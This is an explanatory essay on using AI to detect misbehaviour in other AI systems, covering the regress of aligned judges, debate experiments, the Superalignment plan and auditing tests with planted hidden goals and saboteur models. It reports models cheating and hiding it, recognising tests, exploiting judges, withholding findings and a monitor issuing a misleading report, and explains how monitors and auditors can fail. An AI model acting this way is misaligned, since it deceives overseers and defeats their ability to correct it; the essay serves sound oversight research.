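# Using AI to detect bad AI behaviour: whether the detector must be aligned, and whether people can keep pace

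## Why AI is used to check AI, and the two doubts about it

Automated oversight is the use of AI systems to find bad behaviour in other AI systems. Companies that use AI for real work get back far more code, text and recorded activity than their staff can read, and some of it is too hard for the staff to judge. So they have another AI system read it and then look at what that system reports. According to Transformer's 2026 article *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, were already using language models to read other models' reasoning and look for attempted misuse before late 2025.

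### The terms

The systems that most need checking are AI agents. An agent is a language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text) with access to tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. It works through a task in many steps, often without a person approving each one. It can therefore do harm, such as deleting files, before anyone has reviewed the step, while a chatbot's bad answer has no effect until someone acts on it.

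An AI system is *aligned* if it tries to do what its developers and users intend. The term describes aims rather than skill, so an aligned system, as Transformer points out, may be too stupid to succeed. An aligned system also need not be morally good. One that runs a phishing campaign for a scammer is aligned with its user, but not with a developer who forbade that use. The difference between aims and skill is important for detectors because a detector can miss a fault, or recognise it and not report it, and in both cases people receive no report.

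An *overseer* is a person or AI system whose job is to check another AI system. An *auditor* is an overseer that examines a system before its release or after something has gone wrong. A *monitor* is an overseer that examines a system's activity while it works or shortly afterwards. Published work does not use these terms consistently. For example, *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) counts continuing checks on a deployed system as auditing.

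In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, lists four things that an overseer looks at: the agent's actions, the messages that agents send one another, the internal activations (the numbers a model computes on the way to its output) and the *chain of thought* (the step-by-step reasoning text that a model writes before or between its actions). Suppose an agent changes a test that its program was failing. The change alone could be an honest repair of a bad test, but a line of reasoning just before it about getting a pass without fixing the program would show that it wasn't. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes reading the reasoning as potentially far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several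 rival laboratories, is more guarded, saying that the method misses some misbehaviour and that the property it relies on may be fragile.

Asking an AI system what it did is not enough. The UK AI Security Institute tested models for cheating, that is, pursuing a goal by unintended or unauthorised means, and every model attempted it. The models did not reliably report this when asked. Their chains of thought often did not mention it either, so an overseer that read only the reasoning would have missed some cases.

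### Before release, during work, after an incident

Overseers have three chances to examine a system, which differ in how much time the overseer has and how real the activity is.

Developers have time to test a model before they release it. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, described how the company automates this testing. Staff give an auditing agent a scenario to investigate, such as a shutdown that the model under test can avert only if humans come to harm. The agent tries to get the model to misbehave, and a separate model judges the record of what happened. Leike called this method very imperfect but the best measure of alignment his team had. The agent can stage a disaster repeatedly without hurting anyone, but the UK AI Security Institute reports that the most advanced models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their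 behaviour.

A monitor examines a system's real activity. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes its task as checking whether the system is behaving within approved bounds. A monitor can prevent a harmful act only if it reaches a verdict before the act takes effect. If the verdict comes an hour later, it can at best limit the damage.

After an incident, the auditor again has time and can examine real activity, but the harm has already happened. The auditor has to establish what state the system was in at the time and what had changed, which is hard when vendors keep patching and retraining the model. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* therefore treats the investigation as something developers must prepare for, by keeping records from which someone can later reconstruct the system. Speed harms oversight more while work is in progress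 than on the other two occasions.

### How people fall behind

The worry that people can't keep pace with machines is much older than language models. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, raised it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 6 May 1960). He was arguing against the view that people can always interfere with a machine because people made it. He granted that people may come to understand any machine sooner or later, but if understanding takes longer than the machine's task, their criticism comes too late to matter, much as a driver may react only after the car has hit the wall.

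Wiener argued that being able to switch a machine off is not enough, because human control works by feedback and a working switch is useless to a person who does not know when to use it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient may have sound muscles but cannot stand because he no longer receives signals from them about his position. He also imagined a bottle factory, with nothing hostile or even clever in it, that is programmed for maximum output. Its owner goes bankrupt on unsalable stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

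Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they put into it is the one they want. His conclusion still holds up well. In today's terms, a system that people cannot check in time has to be aligned before it starts.

The machines Wiener knew best played draughts, and anyone could see afterwards who had won. Leike gives another reason people fall behind, which more time would not fix. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he drew a graph in which the difficulty of the tasks AI can do rises with AI progress, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate does not. Beyond the point where the lines cross, he expected failures to start in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training favours those rated highly. Once the raters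 can no longer tell good work from bad, training favours work that looks good to them.

His example is a model that writes an entire code base. People are poor at finding subtle bugs, so they cannot be sure the code is correct. But if a second model points to a line and names the input that breaks it, a person can check that claim fairly easily. This relies on the principle that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it, though Leike allowed for exceptions, for example in cryptography. Methods built on this principle are called *scalable oversight*, and they use AI to help people judge work they could not judge unaided. There is some evidence that this helps. In an experiment that Leike described, people looked for flaws in summaries written by a model, by a person, and by a person who had deliberately planted a subtle flaw. They found more flaws in all three kinds when they had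 critiques from a model, although he called the effect subtle at that stage.

Leike also wanted to know whether the assistant was reporting every problem it could detect. He described one way to measure this in an interview, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). Researchers make a flawed copy of a piece of work and train a model to tell the two versions apart, which shows how well it can detect the flaw. Then they ask the model for a written critique and count how often it mentions the flaw. A large gap between the two figures means that the model can detect flaws that it does not report. Leike said that such an assistant would be, in a sense, "not very aligned".

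Volume is a separate problem from difficulty. Hiring more reviewers helps with volume, up to a point, but not with work that none of them understands. In the same interview, Leike imagined AI doing the work of millions of researchers. He said nobody could look at all of it or give detailed feedback, and reviewers would miss important bugs. By his account, volume became a problem before difficulty did. He wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that alignment research was still "on easy mode" because people could read and understand what the models produced, but by then Anthropic's model Claude was doing most of the transcript reading.

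### The Superalignment plan

The best-known proposal to automate the checking is OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023. It announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, to work out within four years how to align AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Because people would not be able to supervise such systems reliably, the team would build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human researcher and have it do most of the alignment work.

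That system would itself need checking. The team planned to use scalable oversight to provide the training signal. To validate the result, the team would automate the search for problematic behaviour and problematic internals, meaning signs of trouble in the model's internal computations. Finally, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and test whether its techniques detected them.

Leike told Filan that the team would not train the model to pass the validation checks, so that the checks could give independent evidence of whether a model was aligned or only pretending to be. For the search through internals, OpenAI had already used GPT-4 to explain what each neuron in the much smaller GPT-2 responds to. Leike conceded that the explanations were generally not very good, but said the method could cover the whole model. The deliberately misaligned models would pursue something harmless,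 such as getting a person to say a certain catchphrase, much as a company might test its security by hiring someone to break into its offices and shake a hand. He said his own team was badly placed to carry out audits, because an auditor needs to be independent of the laboratory it audits.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the group and reassigned its remaining staff, about 25 people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, cited half a dozen sources who said that the team never got close to the promised share and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Leike said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024),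 the company said it would now integrate the work more deeply with its other research.

So the plan was never properly tested, and its end is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than of whether AI can check AI. Leike took the idea to Anthropic. In August 2026 Anthropic described automated alignment researchers built on its model Claude Opus 4.8. Each one takes a single fault in another model, searches the literature, proposes a remedy, trains the model for about half an hour and tries again. This is much narrower than the 2023 plan. Anthropic considers the work comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark shows whether a remedy works, whereas a human judge might miss errors.

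### The two doubts

One doubt is whether the detector can be trusted. People use an AI detector because they do not know whether another AI system is aligned. If the detector is not aligned either, it may fail to report what it finds, so a clean report is little evidence that the other system is aligned. To rely on the report, people would have to establish that the detector is aligned, which is the same kind of question they wanted the detector to answer. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* asks who audits the auditor when the auditor is an AI model.

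Transformer quotes a stronger version of this doubt from Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Anthropic. He argues that AI systems capable and empowered enough to really help with safety would also be in a position to disempower humanity, so a substantial amount of alignment has to come first. Carlsmith is describing systems that carry out research with wide powers. A monitor that can only read a log and return a score is much more limited, and it may not need to meet the same standard.

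The other doubt is whether people can keep pace, and it rests on two claims. The first is that as AI activity grows faster and larger, people examine and understand a smaller share of it, which leaves gaps in oversight. The second is that AI systems learn to exploit those gaps. The second claim does not follow from the first, since a gap might go unused, but it becomes plausible once training rewards results. A forbidden shortcut that no overseer notices then gets the same reward as honest work, and a system can learn to take it without planning to deceive anyone. The cheating that the UK AI Security Institute found shows that models will take unauthorised routes, but it does not by itself show that they do so more often where there is less oversight.

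The gaps may also widen without anyone noticing. After 25 expert interviews and a literature review, the UK AI Security Institute concluded that existing oversight techniques largely work on today's systems but depend on properties that may not last, such as reasoning in readable text. It identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade, and warned that developers do not routinely track many of the properties involved.

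Each doubt leads to the other. Speed and volume lead people to delegate the checking, and once they have delegated it, the detector's aims start to matter. Wiener did not consider a second machine that checks the first, but his condition applies to it too. People cannot correct a detector that works at machine speed in time, so they need to be sure of its purpose beforehand. The natural remedy is for people to check the detector, but then they again have trouble keeping pace. A person who reads only the cases that a monitor flags can discover its false alarms, but not the bad cases it missed. To find those, somebody has to read some of the unflagged cases or plant known faults among them.

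## Whether a detector of bad behaviour must itself be aligned

### The regress

A person who audits an AI detector adds one more judge to a chain of judges, and critics of automated oversight doubt that the chain ends with a trustworthy one.

1. To detect bad behaviour, a detector has to judge what is bad.
2. A detector capable of that judgement may err, or may judge correctly and mislead people about the result.
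3. People therefore have to check the detector before they rely on it.
4. Checking it takes another judge, and that judge needs checking for the same reason.
5. So the chain either goes on for ever or stops at a judge that people already know to be aligned. People must have established alignment somewhere before a detector can help them establish it.

Alignment researcher John Wentworth makes a version of this argument in his 2022 essay *Godzilla Strategies*. He likens using one AI to oversee another to asking Godzilla to defend Tokyo against Mega-Godzilla, an image he took from a comic piece by James Mickens. Researchers can list the ways such a plan might fail and guard against each, but Wentworth expects a failure that nobody listed. He thinks people could not recover from it, because they brought in the AI overseer to find problems they could not see unaided, and so would not notice when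 it missed one.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith hopes that people can build an AI system that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. He notes that if building this system takes a great deal of AI help, that help has to come from something else, or the plan is circular. He is cautiously optimistic that most of the work needed is experimental, and that people can evaluate it much as they evaluate other science.

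One commenter on Wentworth's essay works for a data storage company, where engineers build reliable machines out of unreliable parts by adding codes that detect and correct errors. The commenter challenged Wentworth's view by proposing an overseer whose only output is a single bit that signals whether to shut the other system down. The commenter argued that if the overseer fails to signal a shutdown when it should, people are no worse off than without it, unless they overrate the protection and take bigger risks. Wentworth answered that storage engineers have a mature mathematical theory of errors while alignment researchers have nothing comparable, and that many AI overseers would tend to fail on the same cases. He also narrowed his claim to plans whose main safeguard is one AI saving people from another, which excludes AI research assistants that work under a person.

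The exception is more serious than the commenter suggested. Developers run detectors partly to decide what they can safely release, so taking a bigger risk after a clean report is the normal way to use them. A one-bit overseer can do little damage by itself, whatever its aims, but a developer who treats the absence of a warning as evidence of safety is relying on both the overseer's aims and its competence.

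### Four properties behind one word

The word "aligned" covers several demands people might make of a detector. It has to know, or be told, which behaviour counts as bad, be able to recognise that behaviour, and report honestly what it recognises. It should also have no reason to favour the system it audits, as it might if both pursued the same hidden aim.

Strictly, only honest reporting and the absence of favouritism are matters of alignment, because they concern a system's aims, whereas knowledge and skill are matters of competence. The second premise of the regress, that a judge may "err or mislead", combines failures of both kinds, although they need different remedies. Better training or clearer instructions may correct errors, but the same training may make a detector that misleads people more effective at doing so.

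One measure of honest reporting, which Leike used in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), is the gap between the flaws a model can detect and those it mentions. He wrote that the gap was surprisingly small in the models of the time, and that his team had struggled to produce a clean example of a model withholding a flaw it could detect. But he was worried that the gap did not shrink as models grew.

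Favouritism is harder to measure. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, describes in *High-level hopes for AI alignment* (2022) how an auditing system with unintended aims might serve them best by finding the most important problems in other systems and not warning anyone. He suggests rewarding auditors and the systems they audit for different things, and making them different enough that coordinating would be hard.

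How aligned a detector must be depends on what kind of detector it is. The simplest kind is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Researchers collect activations from cases labelled, for example, honest or deceptive, and fit a formula that separates the two groups. A more flexible kind is a language model that reads a transcript and gives a verdict. The most powerful is an agent that investigates by itself, choosing what to test and where to look.

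| What the detector needs | Small classifier reading activations | Language model judging a transcript | Agent that investigates by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the standard | None of its own: the people who label its examples supply it | Some: instructions cover the clear cases and the model decides the rest | A good deal: it must recognise faults that nobody described to it |
| Skill | Yes, at one narrow task | Yes, at reading and reasoning | Yes, at searching as well as judging |
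| Honest reporting | Not a separate need: its score is its whole output | Yes: it may notice a fault and leave it out | Yes, including about where it did not look |
| No reason to favour the audited system | Not a separate need: it pursues no aims | Yes, especially if it is a copy of the system it judges | Yes, and its freedom to act raises the stakes |

The small classifier avoids much of the regress. It can't detect deception and then choose to withhold the result, because it has no step between detecting and reporting. It can still fail badly if the labels are wrong, or if the formula has picked up an accidental difference between the two groups of examples. Karnofsky adds that if developers keep correcting a model whenever its internals look bad, they may select a model whose internals only look good. Making the classifier more aligned would not prevent any of these failures.

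Every property matters for the investigating agent. If it avoids a promising line of inquiry without saying so, its report will look the same as one from an honest agent that found nothing there. The transcript judge is an intermediate case. It doesn't choose what it reads, and a developer can give the same transcript to a second judge or a person, so its omissions are easier to find.

### Judging work and producing it

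The most common reply to the regress is that judging work is easier than doing it. If so, people can use a detector that is weaker or narrower than the system it checks, and a weaker system is presumably easier to trust. In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Leike proposed an AI system "sufficiently aligned" to speed up research on aligning its successors. Its answers could leave out some of what it had learned, provided they were sometimes useful. In his later essay, he added that people should still distrust its work and discard whatever they could not rigorously evaluate.

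Leike drew on many fields for evidence that checking something is often easier than producing it. Many mathematical problems have solutions that are quick to check but, most computer scientists believe, slow to find. Football spectators can see who is winning without being able to play. Buyers can compare two phones they could never build. They are much worse at judging nutritional supplements, because checking the contents takes a laboratory, and Leike notes that the market is full of poor products.

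Leike's most telling example is peer review, because alignment research also produces papers. A paper for NeurIPS, a large AI conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours of reviewers' time to assess. When separate committees assessed the same papers, they agreed on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time, but two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, roughly the conference's usual rate, would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also does not show that either committee was right. Leike's stronger evidence is that committees agreed 94% of the time on accepting the highest-rated papers, which suggests that reviewers can at least recognise outstanding work.

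The principle has exceptions that matter for detectors. Writing your own signature, for example, is easier than telling whether a given signature is really yours. Leike concedes that work designed to fool a reviewer may be much harder to assess than ordinary work. A reviewer who doesn't know about a certain kind of hidden flaw will pass code that contains it. If reviewers avoid running the code because it might do damage, he thinks rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding the flaw.

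A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment* goes further, arguing that developers who select for proposals that look promising to a reviewer also select for proposals that fool the reviewer. This is Goodhart's problem, in which a measure loses its value once people, or training, optimise for it. The commenter concludes that when this is the main problem, evaluation is no easier than generation.

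The objection is strong where a detector's verdicts feed back into training, because each round then rewards whatever got past the detector. It is weaker where developers use the detector only for auditing, because the audited system has had less chance to learn the detector's blind spots. A scheming system might still work out what its overseer is likely to miss, so the detector's advantage shrinks in the case people worry about most. Leike's examples cannot show how much of that advantage remains, because they come mostly from work that nobody designed to deceive.

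A specialised oversight assistant is an AI system that gets its advantage from being trained for one part of the checking, such as finding security holes or explaining what a model's internal units do. Many oversight tasks suit this kind of training because the answer is hard to find but easier to confirm. Developers can let the assistant search, confirm its successes automatically and reward them, which produces large amounts of training data without relying on human labels. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained only to describe what single neurons respond to, has outperformed GPT-4, a far larger general model, at that task. The score depended on how well each description predicted the neuron's recorded activity. Some room for gaming the score remains, since another language model turns the descriptions into predictions, but the scorer compares those predictions with measurements rather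 than with somebody's opinion.

Narrow training may also reduce the risk from a detector's hidden aims. Karnofsky argues that a system with hidden aims might come across a security hole during other work and keep it to itself for later use. A system rewarded only for finding and patching holes would do badly in training if it concealed them. He also suggests running several such systems, each of which scores well only by finding holes that the others missed. A system could in principle learn something else from these training incentives. Still, the argument explains how a detector might reliably report one kind of fault without sharing its developers' aims in general.

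A set of narrow assistants covers only the faults its designers thought to train it for. An investigating agent can look for others, which is why developers want one and also why its aims matter much more than those of a narrow assistant.

### Findings that people can check for themselves

People can check some reports without trusting whoever made them. Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating work by examining the output and evaluating it by examining the process that produced it, as people do when they believe a textbook because they know who wrote it and how. In practice, most evaluation mixes the two. The less people can tell from the output, the more they need to know about the process, but with AI systems they often know less about the process than they would with a colleague.

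Mathematical proof lies at one end of this range. Leike describes an AI system that takes a formal statement and returns a proof or a counterexample. A simple program called a proof checker then checks each line of the proof. If the checker accepts the proof, the statement follows from the axioms, whether the system that found it was honest, hostile or guessing.

Reproducible failures come close to this. Suppose an investigating agent reports that a model deletes its own activity log when a certain error message appears. Staff can set up the same situation twenty times and count how often the model deletes the log. If it does so fifteen times, the finding stands even if the agent is completely untrustworthy. Staff still have to decide how serious the behaviour is and whether it would occur in ordinary use.

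This reply works much better when the agent reports a fault than when it reports finding none. Staff can confirm a fault by reproducing one case, but no single case proves that a system has no faults. A report of no faults depends on where the agent looked and where it chose not to look, so staff can't check it without doing the search again. An untrustworthy agent could also mislead people with only true findings, by reporting many trivial faults and leaving out the serious one. Checking each reported fault would not reveal the omission.

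Unlike other methods, formal proof can establish that something never happens, but only if people have described the system mathematically and stated the property exactly. This is feasible for some computer programs, but nobody has a usable formal statement of a property such as "does not scheme" for a large language model, let alone a proof.

When people can't confirm that a detector is aligned, they can test it by hiding known faults in the material. If it reports nearly all of them, then when it reports no faults elsewhere, that is stronger evidence that there are none, at least of a similar kind. How well AI auditors do on such tests can be measured.

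### Debate

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is meant to get honest reports from AI systems that may not be honest. Two systems argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and the winner gets the reward. This gives each system a reason to expose the other's dishonesty.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of debate for reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge assigns the training rewards. One model plays two roles, Alice and Bob. Alice writes a solution to a mathematics problem, ending in a final answer, and Bob writes a critique of it. The judge, a smaller model, reads the problem, the solution and the critique, but not the official answer, and votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is correct. If six votes go to Alice, she receives a reward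 of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. In a longer version, Alice may also reply to the critique before the judge votes.

Neither player in a debate has to care about the truth. Bob is rewarded for persuading the judge that Alice is wrong, and Alice is rewarded for making claims he can't successfully attack. Debate gives people true answers only if it is easier to persuade the judge of a correct claim than a false one. Otherwise, debate rewards whichever player is better at manipulating the judge.

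A human judge may not be able to tell which of two debating AIs is lying. Some false claims are easy to make and hard to refute. In Leike's example, a debater falsely claims that a very large number is prime. An honest opponent has to find a divisor to refute this, which may take more computing power than anyone has. Leike answers that the judge should reject any claim that comes without evidence. This protects the judge from the liar, but it also means rejecting true answers that the honest side could not prove. Karnofsky is unsure whether a person could follow the argument once both sides are much cleverer than the judge. He compares the judge to an eight-year-old listening to one adult accuse another of deceiving the child.

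*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early experiment, which had encouraging results. Two copies of a model argued over three rounds for different answers to questions about science fiction stories, which the debaters could read but the judges could not. A tool marked each quotation that appeared in the text, and the researchers told the judges to trust only those. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, against 60% when they had only the question and the two answers. In consultancy, where they questioned a single AI adviser assigned to argue for one answer, they were right 78% of the time. AI judges were right 76% of the time with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% with no help.

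The same experiment tested whether truth has the advantage. As the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the debaters improved more at defending correct answers than wrong ones, and the judges became more accurate. More persuasive single advisers made the judges less accurate. But the judges lacked information rather than ability, and they could rely on the marked quotations whoever supplied them. The result may not apply to a judge who has all the information and still can't follow the problem.

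Results from 2025 and 2026 are more mixed. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with a single adviser on claims about Covid and the climate. AI judges were much more accurate when the adviser argued for the truth and much less accurate when it argued for a falsehood. Debate gave smaller gains than a truthful adviser, but accuracy was steadier. When people do not trust a detector, steady accuracy is worth more than the chance of a larger gain, because they cannot tell beforehand whether the detector will argue for the truth.

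Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without a hidden text in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Claude Opus 4.5 debated itself on little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft, and judges chose which of two statements was true. The researchers designed the experiment so that about half of the judges would start with a false belief about the subject. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, but did not improve with a single adviser. Even after a debate, more than four in ten still chose the false statement.

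AI judges improved little or not at all in most settings. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Truth can also lose its advantage when similar judges deliberate in a group. Carro and colleagues found that a lone judge with the right answer gave way to the majority more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer did, even though the judge who was right had reported more confidence. The pattern reversed on panels of diverse judges. When human judges instead cast weighted votes without deliberating, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

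*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers the most useful explanation of what separates the successes from the failures. AI judges saw programming problems and visual logic puzzles in full, along with a stronger model's answer, which a critic then agreed or disagreed with. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, the critic clearly helped, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. In the other two it made no difference. Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the failed pairings, the judges did much less checking of their own once a critic had spoken, and treated its claims as evidence in themselves. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are few. Both conditions also failed together each time, so it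 is not yet known how much each one contributes.

In debate, useful critics gave the judge checkable evidence, such as an input that broke the program or a square in the puzzle that the answer got wrong. The judge could then verify the point without trusting the critic. A single critique from an independent model gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable at this stage.

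These experiments used debate to judge finished answers. Kenton and colleagues used it in training, where a model has thousands of chances to learn what the judge will accept. Without a critic, their model soon learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for training on the official answers. The gain at the peak is small, but accuracy also stayed near the peak, which matters more because people who lack the official answers would not know when to stop training.

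The team also started some runs with prompts that made the model misaligned. Training still raised accuracy, and debate did better than the version without a critic. This is the most direct evidence that the rules of a debate can partly substitute for good aims, although misalignment from a prompt is shallower than an aim the model acquired in training.

But the critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew long and he won on almost every problem, whether Alice was right or not, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but it also kept him from explaining difficult points fully. The researchers think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless somebody restricts the players. People had to notice the fault and change the rules, which they could do because the mathematics problems had official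 answers to compare with the judge's verdicts.

Debate therefore depends less on the debaters' honesty and more on the judge. A human judge who can follow the argument removes the need to trust another AI model. With an AI judge, the question of alignment arises again, but it is less serious. A small model whose developers leave it unchanged during training has little opportunity to pursue its own aims, but it has many weaknesses, and the debaters have a strong incentive to find them.

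### Deciding what counts as misalignment

Everything so far has assumed that somebody has decided what the detector should look for. Critics of automated oversight can fairly object that this is a separate task. Somebody has to specify the standard that behaviour is tested against, decide which cases it covers, and judge whether a surprising result shows a fault in the model or in the standard. AI systems already do much of the testing, but specifying the standard is harder to hand over to them because developers have no further standard to check the answer against.

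A company might forbid its coding agent to open customer records without permission. During an outage, the agent reads an error log that contains customers' addresses. A detector can establish which file the agent opened and when, but whether the agent broke the rule depends on what the company meant by it, and the company may never have considered this case. A language model judging the transcript will still return a verdict, and in doing so it adds to the rule. The company won't know about the addition unless someone reads the verdict.

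Carlsmith explains why people would struggle to check such decisions. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work improves a number that anyone can read. Much of science has no single number, but experiments can prove its theories wrong. In what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy, forecasting the distant future and some alignment theory, people can do little except think and argue, and they often keep disagreeing. Deciding what counts as misalignment is largely conceptual research. The best replies to the regress, reproducing a failure or checking a proof, are of little help with it. Debate might help, but its strongest results come from questions with known answers.

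This does not mean that people must write down every rule in advance. Officials in large organisations constantly apply rules to cases the rules did not foresee, and others accept their discretion without inspecting each decision. On this view, a detector could also have some discretion if it handled unusual cases predictably and people could find and correct its mistakes. That sounds reasonable for small decisions, such as how to classify the error log. But people would need evidence of both conditions, which is hard to collect if an AI system behaves differently when it recognises a test. A mistake in the standard is also worse than a mistake in applying it, because a bad definition distorts every verdict that relies on it, not just the verdict on one misread transcript. It also distorts the tests of the detector, because whoever plants the known faults uses the same definition to choose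 them.

People can reduce the difficulty by settling unclear cases themselves. The detector would flag each such case and return it with the relevant passage and the rule in question. The company in the example would then learn that its rule has a gap, and could decide whether reading a log during an outage is acceptable. The detector does not need good values for this, but it must report honestly and be skilled enough to recognise an unclear case.

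### How far the argument reaches

The regress argument does show that people need a reason to trust an AI detector's verdict beyond the verdict itself. If they trust the detector only because a second AI system approved it, and trust the second only because a third approved it, they have no reason to trust any of them. At some point they need a reason other than another AI system's approval. Whether an AI system can extend trust from one generation of models to the next is a separate problem.

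The argument's fourth premise is wrong because checking a judge does not always require another judge with the same power to mislead. When staff rerun a failure or compare a quotation with the original text, they check a detector without relying on another judge that could mislead them. The chain of checks can therefore end without an aligned AI system. The argument also treats trust in a detector as all or nothing, although people can trust it for one purpose and not for another. For example, a hostile critic can still correctly identify an input that crashes a program.

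People need evidence about a detector's aims as well as its skill when it reports that all is well and they can't repeat the search, or when it decides for itself what counts as bad. A developer can therefore act on a failure that an untrusted agent found, once its own staff have reproduced it, but it should not treat the agent finding nothing as a reason to release a model.

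## How well AI auditors find faults, and why several can miss the same one

Researchers test how well an auditor finds faults by training a model to have a bad habit or a hidden aim. The auditor, who isn't told what the fault is, then tries to find it. This lets researchers work out the *catch rate*, the share of bad cases the auditor flags. If some of the models are sound, researchers can also work out the *false alarm rate*, the share of harmless cases the auditor flags.

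### Tests with planted faults

Anthropic's tests of AI auditors build on a game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The researchers taught a language model about errors made by reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning from human feedback. They then trained the language model to exploit some of these errors. It went on to exploit others that its training had never rewarded, so it had apparently acquired a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly. Four teams of human researchers then investigated the model without knowing about this aim.

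People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. They also differ in skill, and there are too few experts for reliable statistics. Researchers can restart an AI auditor from the same state as often as they like, so they can give it one extra tool and see whether its success rate changes.

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported results for three AI auditors. One, an investigator, could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activations. It found the hidden aim in 13% of runs of the game that the human teams had played. It tended to fix on an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Both figures may overstate the investigator's ability, because Anthropic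 had also used this game to develop it.

Another agent wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had named. In 88% of runs, its test could tell models with the behaviour from models without it. The remaining agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel to look for anything worrying, and found seven of ten planted behaviours. It also produced many suspicious transcripts for a person to read. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but an auditor seems to do far better when somebody tells it what to look for.

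Anthropic's *Petri*, released in October 2025, is a free tool for staging such conversations. Anthropic tried it on 14 leading models with 111 starting instructions, and it drew out deception, attempts to subvert oversight and cooperation with misuse. Nobody had planted these faults, so the trial showed that the tool finds real problems but not how many it misses.

### Results from 2026

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and included two versions without this training. They did not train the saboteurs to hide the sabotage. Anthropic's internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting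 instructions. A researcher who does the same job in real audits then had two hours to classify the five models.

The researcher classified all five models correctly. The automated auditor's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, although it almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts. It lost these findings when condensing thousands of transcripts into one report, because even the harmless models misbehaved erratically and the serious cases did not stand out. The researcher found the serious cases by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. Treutlein and colleagues think the automated auditor would have succeeded unaided if they had compared the saboteurs with the released version of Claude, which misbehaves much less.

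A result from one of the two harmless models bears on the first doubt about AI detectors. When the audit used this model as a monitor, it gave a clearly false and misleading report. This happened in a single transcript, and the researcher found no other clear sign of sabotage in the model, but it had not been trained to mislead anyone.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), another test, covers far more faults. It consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, arguing against AI regulation or secretly favouring a country. The researchers planted each behaviour in four ways, combining two methods of teaching it with two methods of training the model not to confess. Before the training against confession, models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents confessed in response to about 51% of prompts, and those that had learned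 it from sample conversations confessed in response to about 9%. The more effective method of training against confession cut these figures to about 2% and 1%.

An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It succeeded about 37% of the time with conversation alone and more than half the time with the best tools. The scoring was generous because the investigator could submit up to ten guesses and needed only one to be right. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure false alarms.

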